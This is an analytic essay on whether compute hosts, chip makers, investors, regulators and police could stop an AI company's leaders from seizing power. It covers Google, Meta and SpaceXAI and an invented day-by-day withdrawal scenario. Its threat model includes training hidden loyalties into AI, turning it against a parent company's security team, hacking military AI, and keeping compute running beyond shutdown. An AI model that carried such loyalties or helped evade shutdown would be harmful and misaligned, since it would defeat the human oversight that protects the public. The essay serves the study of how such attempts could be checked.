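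Relying on one host is risky, however, because a leader would have to win over only that host. If either of two hosts could stop an attempt to seize power, the leader would have to win over both, but each host could again wait for the other to act.

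## AI developers inside large technology companies

Amazon or Microsoft could cut off Anthropic's computing power because they are separate companies. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are vertically integrated. Each belongs to a parent company that also owns data centers and, in some cases, designs chips and sells the finished AI through its own products. Most of their machines have no independent host that could switch them off. Their founders also hold enough votes to stop other shareholders from removing them.

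| | Google | Meta | SpaceXAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centers | Mostly its own, plus some compute rented from SpaceX | Mostly its own, plus leased sites | Its own, including Colossus and Colossus II |
| Chips | Mainly its own designs, developed with Broadcom | Nvidia's, and its own designs developed with Broadcom | Nvidia's |
| Parent's main income | Advertising and cloud services | Advertising | AI services and rented compute, satellite internet, rocket launches |
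| Largest votes | Larry Page 27.4%, Sergey Brin 25.3% | Mark Zuckerberg 60.6% | Elon Musk 85.1%, before the June 2026 listing |

### Google

Google depends on outsiders less than the other two do. It owns its data centers, designs its TPU chips, and reaches users through its search engine and Android phone software.

Page and Brin, who founded Google, own most of the Class B shares in its parent company, Alphabet. Each of these shares carries ten votes. Alphabet (2026) reported that together they had 52.7% of the votes in April, enough to elect every director. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had less than 1%.

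Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone. If they disagreed, Page would need about 48% of the other shareholders' votes to win, and Brin about 52%. A founder who wanted to use Google to seize power would therefore have to persuade either the other founder or shareholders with about half of the remaining votes.

In June, Alphabet sold investors $16.75 billion of securities, split equally between two new series, according to its two prospectuses (Alphabet, 2026). That is less than half of what Meta now invests in a single quarter.

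### Meta

Meta owns most of its data centers, but its giant Hyperion site in Louisiana belongs to a venture that is 80% owned by funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta manages the site for the venture, so the funds are poorly placed to cut off its electricity.

Broadcom helps Meta design some of its chips, according to TheStreet Pro's *Broadcom and OpenAI Make an AI Chip Splash with Jalapeño*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sat on Meta's board, where he could learn more about the company than a supplier normally does. Meta (2026) announced that he would leave the board in May.

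Gerut (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that Zuckerberg has 60.6% of Meta's votes but owns only 13.4% of the company. This majority lets him elect every director by himself.

Meta decided in late 2025 that it needed outside capital to pay for AI. When a company sells new voting shares, its founder's percentage of the votes falls. Meta could have raised about $700 billion this way before Zuckerberg lost his majority, but a plan it announced in October 2026 would remove that limit. Every shareholder would receive one nonvoting Class C share for each share they already owned. Meta could then issue more Class C shares to raise cash or buy companies. Hoffman (2026) points out in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that Meta could also use them to recruit AI stars.

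Zuckerberg could sell a fifth of his Class C shares immediately. He could sell the rest only if he sold or converted an equal number of his voting shares. If Class C shares were worth as much as the company's other shares, selling the first fifth would reduce his stake from 13.4% to about 12.1% without reducing his votes.

The directors who negotiated the non-voting share plan with Zuckerberg discussed resigning if they could not reach an agreement. A week after Meta announced the plan, shareholders sued to block it, complaining that he "has always been fixated with his control" (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). Zuckerberg will still have 60.6% of the votes if they win.

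Investors have some influence over how fast Meta grows. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, argues that the company may need to raise that amount from outside very soon. But Meta needs the money to build new data centers, not to run its existing ones. In the third quarter of 2026, its business brought in about $32.8 billion in cash after running costs, and it spent $34.9 billion on investment, leaving free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion. If investors refused to provide more, Meta could stop building and keep its existing machines running on its own income.

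### SpaceXAI

Musk merged his AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), into SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's AI business as "highly vertically integrated". SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of compute by mid-2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

SpaceX relies more on other companies for chips than Google does. In August, Musk said SpaceX would build its infrastructure exclusively with Nvidia's chips (Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026)). SpaceX also plans to design and manufacture chips with Tesla and Intel in a project called Terafab, but as of June it had agreed with Tesla only on a general framework, without a schedule or budget.

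SpaceX had about $100 billion in cash and securities in August. It invested $19.6 billion in the third quarter, so those reserves alone could fund about five quarters at that rate. After that, it may depend more on lenders. Gerut cites a forecast that SpaceX's debt will reach $350 billion in 2029, nearly seven times the 2025 figure.

Musk's voting control is the strongest of the three. Before the company listed, he held 12.3% of the Class A shares, which have one vote each, and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which have ten (investingLive, 2026). That gave him 85.1% of all votes. Investors put the figure at 79% in a letter reported by Fortune (2026), although Musk owned only 42% of the equity.

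About a fifth of the votes come from shares that Musk has not yet earned but can already vote. He will keep most of these shares only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of a million people on Mars.

Selling more stock to the public would barely weaken Musk's control. If SpaceX doubled the number of Class A shares it had before the listing, he would still have about 77% of the votes. At $162 a share, the maximum price in SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), the new shares would raise $1.1 trillion. Even if Musk lost his overall majority, the Class B shares would elect most of the board. SpaceX's bylaws also require some shareholder claims to go to private arbitration instead of court.

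### What outsiders can still withhold

All three companies still depend on others for factories, customers and permission, but none of the partners in the table could quickly stop a company's machines just by ending its own business with that company.

| Outsider | What it can withhold | When the company would notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC | Newly manufactured chips | After several months |
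| Advertisers | Revenue | Within days |
| Apple | Access to iPhones | Within hours |
| Lenders | New loans | When the company next ran short of cash |
| Government, as regulator and customer | Licenses and contracts | Within days or months |

Even Google, which designs its own chips, depends on TSMC to make them. If Terafab succeeded, SpaceX might eventually escape this dependence.

Google and Meta sell advertising to so many businesses that even a well-known boycott may have little effect. More than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in July 2020 over hate speech, but its revenue still rose 22% in the third quarter. Advertisers did much more damage to X by leaving, though over several years. An overt seizure of power would probably drive away more advertisers than Facebook or X lost, but Meta could pay for its electricity for a long time without them.

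Apple can act much faster. In January 2019, it revoked a certificate that Facebook used to distribute iPhone apps to its staff, after Facebook had misused it to collect data from the public. The internal apps stopped working within hours, and Apple restored them the next day. Apple could also remove Meta's public apps from its store. That would hurt Meta's business and its ability to reach the public, but not affect an AI system running in Meta's data centers. Google is less exposed to Apple because it controls Android.

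SpaceX needs launch licenses from the Federal Aviation Administration and radio licenses from the Federal Communications Commission. Suspending a launch license would not stop the chips in Memphis from running, and the government would hesitate to suspend one because it relies on SpaceX's rockets. In 2025, SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions and all five US crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station.

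Launch licenses would matter more if SpaceX carried out its plan to put AI data centers in orbit. Police could not enter them and no utility could cut their power. Officials could still try to seize the ground stations or jam the signals, but a data center would be easiest to stop before launch.

The power utility and the police remain the outsiders best placed to shut down data centers on Earth, though SpaceX has installed large batteries that might keep some chips running for a few hours after the utility cuts the power.

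### When the plotter has a boss

The head of an AI division depends on the parent company for both the job and computing power. If the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, tried to seize power, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could dismiss them and order data center staff to cancel the division's accounts the same day. He wouldn't have to give 90 days' notice under a contract, wait for competitors to act, or worry about taking part in an illegal boycott.

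Google could investigate its AI division more easily than a cloud provider could investigate a customer, because Google has not promised to keep the division's files private. Google's security staff could read internal messages and check what the division's AI agents had been doing.

In the first section's invented example, a plotter who depended on an outside host had an expected loss of 6% of the company's compute. Suppose a parent company is as likely as that host to notice a plot (a 0.5 chance), twice as likely to act on it (0.8), and able to remove all of the compute. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 100% = 40%. By this measure, a division head risks losing much more compute than the chief executive of an independent company with several hosts.

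The parent company might still fail to act. Its executives may rely on the division head to tell them what the latest model can do, and may worry that dismissing a popular leader would make researchers leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. A plotter who had trained hidden loyalties into the company's AI might also be able to use it against the parent's security team.

### When the plotter controls the parent

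A controlling shareholder who tries to seize power can use the parent company's powers that would otherwise stand in the way. For example, the data center staff who could shut down a disloyal AI division would be taking orders from that shareholder.

| Possible plotter | Who could dismiss them | Who could cut off the machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head of an AI division | The parent's chief executive | The parent's own staff |
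| Sundar Pichai at Alphabet | The board | The parent's own staff, on the board's orders |
| Mark Zuckerberg at Meta | The board, until he replaced it | Staff who sided with the board, the power utility or police |
| Elon Musk at SpaceX | Holders of Class B shares, mainly Musk himself | Staff who disobeyed him, the power utility or police |

Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could use his votes to replace them and get his job back. Until he did, employees and the police would know that he had no legal authority to run the company. A mass resignation, like the one the directors considered over the share plan, would let him choose a new board but would also warn everyone outside the company.

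SpaceX's directors can't remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune reports that only a vote of the Class B shares can do so. According to the investors' letter, he could be fired only if he voted for his own removal.

Page and Brin don't run Alphabet day to day, so to use Google's AI in a plot, they would need Pichai's cooperation or a more obedient chief executive. Replacing Pichai would attract attention.

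Employees are the closest substitute for an independent compute supplier. A technician at Meta could turn off a machine or refuse to restart one, but would have to defy their employer, whereas a technician at Amazon who cut off Anthropic would be following their employer's orders.

### More to lose

A controlling owner with a large, profitable business might be more cautious than the head of a young company, because the owner could lose the whole business if an attempt to seize power failed. Musk's 42% of SpaceX would have been worth about $740 billion at the $1.77 trillion valuation Hancock expected for the listing.

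How much this matters depends on what else the business provides. Suppose a leader gains G from a successful attempt to seize power, loses L from a failed one, and chooses the option with the higher expected value. The leader will try only if the chance of success is above L/(G + L). In this invented example, G is always 1, but an owner with a large business has three times as much to lose and so needs a higher chance of success before trying.

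| Leader | Loss from failure | Chance of success needed | Actual chance | Makes the attempt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head of an independent company | 1 | 50% | 40% | No |
| Controlling owner, slightly better placed | 3 | 75% | 60% | No |
| Controlling owner, much better placed | 3 | 75% | 80% | Yes |

An owner with a larger business has more to lose, and so would require a higher chance of success before trying to seize power. But owning the data centers and having plenty of cash also make success more likely. The owner could therefore be either more or less dangerous than the head of an independent company.

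The extra wealth may also deter an owner less than it appears to. Someone who loses half of $740 billion can still buy almost anything, and a plotter of ordinary means would have just as much reason to fear prison. An owner who seized power would also keep the business, whereas an outside investor would have to hope that the new ruler honored its shares.

Owners have already taken large risks with their businesses for other goals. Musk stayed in politics while Tesla lost sales, and Zuckerberg has let Meta's free cash flow turn negative to compete in AI. These cases suggest that owners who cannot be fired may accept losses for which a board would dismiss an ordinary chief executive. Both men were acting legally, however, so neither case shows that they would risk everything on a coup.

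Fear of losing the business would deter an owner least when the owner already expected to lose it. In Forethought's drone scenario, the chief executive moves to seize power when the government tries to break up the company. An owner who thought a rival's AI would soon make the business worthless would also have less to lose.

### OpenAI's own chip and data centers

Independent AI companies are trying to control more of their own supplies, usually to save money or get compute sooner. In June 2026, OpenAI announced Jalapeño, its first chip, which it developed with Broadcom in nine months. OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom contributed expertise in connecting chips (Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026)).

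OpenAI's Jalapeño chip will make the company less dependent on Nvidia for answering requests, but it isn't meant for training models. OpenAI will still need TSMC to manufacture the chip (TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*). It also plans to install the chips with data center partners, and Microsoft is likely to buy 40% of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*. The partners could still switch off the chips they host.

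OpenAI has had less success in building its own data centers. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted a 1-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas, to be the first it built itself, but the Japanese investment company SoftBank wanted to develop and own the site. OpenAI negotiated with SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, in the fall of 2025. In January 2026, each company invested $500 million in SB Energy, which will build and operate the site.

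The data center will follow OpenAI's design, but Epoch AI (2026) finds that SoftBank will own the hardware there and at a site in Ohio. Oracle will own the hardware at the other US sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, according to the same source. OpenAI has gained more say over how suppliers build its compute than over who can turn it off. Anthropic's dedicated sites also give it somewhat more say over how its compute is built.

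### Renting compute to competitors

SpaceX and Google also rent compute to other AI developers, including Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, newly signed cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the $2.56 billion in revenue from SpaceX's AI business, according to SiliconANGLE.

These companies now rent compute to outside customers who could leave in protest, but their departure would free the chips for the company's own use. Suppose a company owns 100 units of compute and rents out 60. If every customer left, the company would lose the rent, but the compute available for its own projects would rise from 40 units to 100. A company leader planning to seize power within weeks might prefer the extra compute to the rent.

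If Larry Page and Sergey Brin tried to seize power, they could also have Google stop renting compute to rival AI developers such as Anthropic. Those developers would then lose compute just when a government might want their help in stopping the attempt. Page and Brin could harm Anthropic more this way than Anthropic could harm Google by taking its business elsewhere.

A mass eviction would be hard to hide, because Anthropic would know within minutes that it had lost its machines and its customers would notice soon afterward. But they might not recognize it as part of a coup, because Musk has said that SpaceX might need its compute back for ordinary business reasons.

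## A withdrawal worked through day by day

Suppose the leaders of two AI companies openly defy the law on the same day. Company A rents its machines from four hosts and loses 90% of its compute within 17 days, though it still has $246 billion in cash. Company B owns its machines and still has 95% of its compute a year later.

Company A's finances are modeled on Anthropic's and Company B's on those of Google's parent, Alphabet. Everything their leaders and partners do is invented.

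### What the example assumes

| | Company A | Company B | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute on day 0 | 100 units, from hosts that supply 40, 30, 20 and 10 | 100 units, in its own data centers | The 40 is the earlier estimate for SpaceX's share; the rest is assumed |
| Cash on day 0 | $249 billion | $131 billion | Company accounts; probably too low for B |
| Revenue afterward | None | Half | Assumed |
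| New chips | None | None | Assumed |
| Compute the leaders' plan needs | 40 units | 40 units | Assumed |
| Staff | Enough stay to run the machines | The same | Assumed |
| Police and regulators | Do nothing at first | The same | Assumed, to isolate the effect of partners |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments at the end of September. Company A's $249 billion is the sum of these and about $117 billion from the stock market listing. It excludes $14.8 billion of unused credit.

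Company A has no revenue because its leaders cut off customers on day 0 to free the chips. Its compute bill starts at $5.8 billion a month, half of it owed to the 40-unit host, and falls as hosts leave because the company stops paying them. Its other costs stay at $1.9 billion a month.

The reference point for Company B's cash is Anthropic's reserves before its listing, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts at $131 billion. According to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), only two non-bank companies, one of them Google, had more at the end of June.

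Alphabet had revenue of $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Its operating income was $40.6 billion, after deducting $17.0 billion of depreciation and share-based pay, neither of which used cash (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Before taxes and changes in unpaid bills and inventory, the business produced $57.6 billion in cash. If it lost half its revenue and cut no costs, it would lose $6.2 billion in cash a quarter, or $2.1 billion a month. The loss would probably be smaller, because Google pays other websites less when it sells fewer advertisements.

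### The first hours

On the morning of day 0, the leaders of each company announce that they will no longer obey the courts. Company A's 30-unit host holds an emergency meeting, decides that the company has broken the rules, and suspends service six hours later.

Company A now has 70 units. Before day 0, customers used 25 of its 100 units and its leaders had the other 75 for their own projects, so the leaders have lost only 5. They can also choose what to keep running. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to spread its work across several clouds and four companies' chips. A company with similar software could move its most important jobs to the remaining hosts.

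Company B has no host to lose. Apple removes its apps from iPhones, which hurts its business but leaves all 100 units running.

### The first week

On day 2 Company A's 20-unit host sees that the first host has left and leaves too, so 50 units remain. On day 3 the 40-unit host tells Company A that it will suspend service that night. The company's lawyers go to court, and a judge temporarily forbids the suspension. In US federal courts such an order can last up to 14 days before the judge has heard the other side.

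This is a generous assumption, since even Parler failed to get a similar order against Amazon. But a judge might grant one out of concern for a hospital that relied on the same machines, or out of sympathy for the leaders. The order would restrain only the host, because the company no longer obeys courts.

The 10-unit host refuses to act at all. It has borrowed against its contract with Company A and would go bankrupt without the rent.

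By the end of the week, Company B has lost its chip suppliers, its lenders and half its customers. Losing the suppliers saves it money. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, more than its whole business brought in, and Company B can no longer spend most of that.

### Ninety days and one year

The court order expires on day 17, and the 40-unit host switches off its machines. This leaves Company A with 10 units, too few for the plan.

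| Time | Company A | Partners gone from A | Company B | Partners gone from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 70 units, $249 billion | Customers, 30-unit host | 100 units, $131 billion | Apple |
| 7 days | 50 units, $248 billion | Also the 20-unit host, investors and lenders | 100 units, $131 billion | Also half the customers, chip makers, investors and lenders |
| 17 days | 10 units, $246 billion | Also the 40-unit host | 99.8 units, $130 billion | No others |
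| 90 days | 10 units, $240 billion | No others | 98.8 units, $125 billion | No others |
| 1 year | 10 units, $218 billion | No others | 95 units, $106 billion | No others |

Company B loses a little compute because chips fail at the 5% a year assumed earlier. The 10-unit host repairs its own chips, so Company A loses none.

After a year, Company A is still extremely rich but has few machines to spend its money on. Company B has less than half as much cash but almost all the compute it started with.

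These figures apply only if the companies can still spend their money, but banks hold most of it. A bank that received a court order could freeze an account within hours. Company A would then miss its monthly rent payment of about $0.5 billion to the 10-unit host. If the contract allowed 30 days to pay an overdue bill, that host might leave after about two months, for purely commercial reasons. Company B would struggle to pay its staff and electricity bills, though utilities normally give notice before disconnecting a customer.

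### Three days, three months or two years

A partner can stop an attempt only if:

time to notice + time to decide + withdrawal time < time until the leader no longer needs what the partner supplies

Forethought describes several ways to seize power, which would probably take very different amounts of time. A leader with unmatched hacking ability might take over military AI systems in days. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, as long as those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Designing and building new weapons might take months, even with AI doing the work, and building an industrial base might take years. The durations below are assumptions.

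| Partner | Time until its withdrawal matters | Three-day attempt | Three-month attempt | Two-year attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host that suspends at once | 6 hours to 3 days | Might stop it | Could stop it | Could stop it |
| Host delayed by a court | 17 days | Too late | Could stop it | Could stop it |
| Host that gives 90 days' notice | At least 90 days | Too late | Too late | Could stop it |
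| Customers and lenders | Weeks to years, depending on cash | Too late | Only if the company has little cash | Could stop it in most cases |
| Chip makers | A year or more | Too late | Too late | Could stop a plan that needs growth |

If the attempt lasts three days, Company A has 50 units when it ends, so the plan succeeds. The court order makes no difference because the host supplying 40 units doesn't decide until day 3. If the host had switched off its machines on day 2 without warning, the plan would have failed.

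The government could also intervene that quickly. An order on day 1 could make all four hosts stop, including the one that refused. Company B would be harder to shut down. Suppose it has ten equal sites, and police and engineers can close two a day from day 1. It still has 60 units after day 2 and doesn't fall below 40 until day 4. Utilities could cut the power to all ten sites at once, but backup generators could delay the shutdown, especially if fuel trucks could reach them.

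Company A's hosts stop the attempt on day 17. Its customers and lenders could not have stopped it without the hosts. If the company had lost all its revenue but kept all four hosts, its $249 billion would have lasted about 25 months, allowing for larger compute bills after the first year. A company with the same costs but only $20 billion would run out in about 11 weeks, so its customers and lenders would have far more power to stop an attempt.

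None of Company B's partners can stop it in three months. Only the state or its own employees could.

A two-year plan would probably need more compute than the company had on day 0. Suppose it needs 200 units by the end. Without new chips, Company B would have about 90 after two years, compared with 900 if it had tripled its compute each year. Chip makers could therefore stop the plan by refusing to sell.

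Investors matter over this period too. If Company B lost half its revenue but could still get chips and kept spending $51.4 billion a quarter on growth, it would run out of cash in about seven months. It would then have to take out new loans or scale back its growth plan.

### A plot that stays secret until its last week

If the leaders work in secret for two years and reveal the plot only in the last seven days, customers, investors and compute suppliers have a week to respond.

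If Company A's hosts behave as before, the company has 50 units at the end of the week, and the plan succeeds. Without the court order, it would have had only 10 units after day 3, and the plan would have failed.

The leaders have also had two years to prepare. They can find out which host is most likely to stay, move their essential work there, and draw the $14.8 billion of credit while lenders still trust them. By the last week they may have finished the work that needed the most compute, such as training a hidden loyalty into military AI. If they now need only 10 units, the reluctant host alone can keep the plot going.

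The government has a better chance against Company B in this case than in the three-day attempt. If police start closing its sites on day 1, they bring it below 40 units on day 4, with three days to spare. But if the plot needs only 10 units by then, they have to close all ten sites, which takes until day 5.

### A seizure made of small steps

A gradual seizure might never include a day 0. The company could lobby for a law, win a contract to advise a ministry, and later write that ministry's decisions. Forethought points out that no sharp line separates some ways of misusing AI to gain power from ordinary legal activities such as lobbying.

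Suppose we rate how serious the leaders' conduct is from 0 to 100, where 100 is an open coup, and the rating rises from 0 to 100 over 24 equal monthly steps of about four points. A host that would leave only if the rating jumped by 30 points in one month would never leave.

A host that set a fixed limit in advance would do better. At a limit of 50, it would leave in month 12. But hosts would probably choose different limits:

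| Host | Limit | Month it leaves | Compute left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 units | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| 20 units | 50 | 12 | 50 |
| 40 units | 70 | 17 | 10 |
| 10 units | None | Never | 10 |

The same three hosts leave as in the open attempt, but over seven months instead of 17 days. If the company finds 30 replacement units by month 17, it never falls below the 40 it needs. Customers and lenders have the same difficulty, because each month's news looks much like the last.

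### Stopping an attempt and deterring one

A customer, investor or compute supplier stops an attempt to seize power by taking away something the leaders still need to finish. It deters an attempt if the leaders decide not to try because they expect its response, even if that response is a penalty that couldn't stop them.

Company A might owe its hosts enormous damages if the seizure failed. According to Sean, Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, more than Company A has in cash. Courts would normally subtract what the hosts earned by renting the machines to someone else, and a judgment could take years. A leader who expected to succeed could ignore this threat, but one who expected to fail would face losing the company as well as going to prison.

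The earlier comparison of leaders with more and less to lose also gives the minimum penalty needed to deter an attempt. If a leader values success at 1 and believes its probability is p, the penalty for failure must be at least p/(1 − p).

| Leader's estimate of the chance of success | Penalty needed to deter the attempt |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 95% | 19 |

A late penalty worth 2 would deter a leader who saw a 50% chance of success but not one who saw an 80% chance. Partners would do better to deter the more confident leader by reducing the chance of success. If a host that could act within hours lowered that leader's estimate from 80% to 60%, the penalty needed would be only 1.5, so a penalty of 2 would be enough.

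Some partners could stop an attempt without deterring it. If the leaders wrongly believed that the 40-unit host would stay loyal, they would go ahead and then fail. Hosts that want to deter a seizure therefore have to say in advance what they would do, though this also gives a determined leader time to find other machines.

Penalties can stop deterring leaders once an attempt has begun. If every partner has left for good and the leaders already expect prison, they gain little by giving up. A host that promised to restore service to the company under new management would at least give the other executives a reason to remove the leader.

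### The assumption that matters most

The compute the plan needs makes the biggest difference to Company A. The table changes one assumption at a time in the open attempt.

| Change | How long Company A has enough compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17 days |
| The plan needs 60 units | 2 days |
| The plan needs 10 units | No limit |
| No court order | 3 days |
| The 40-unit host refuses to act, and the court delays the 10-unit host | No limit |
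| Company A starts with half the cash | 17 days |

Halving Company A's cash doesn't change the outcome, because the company runs out of machines long before it runs out of money. The size of a host that refuses to join the withdrawal matters almost as much as the size of the leaders' plan, because that host protects them only if it supplies all the compute they need.

The compute needed could also fall during a long attempt, as AI improves the software it runs on. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it may soon see what its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If better software halved the compute needed every four months, a plan that needed 40 units on day 0 would need only 10 after eight months. Company A's leaders, whose hosts had stopped them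 on day 17, could then try again with the machines they had left.
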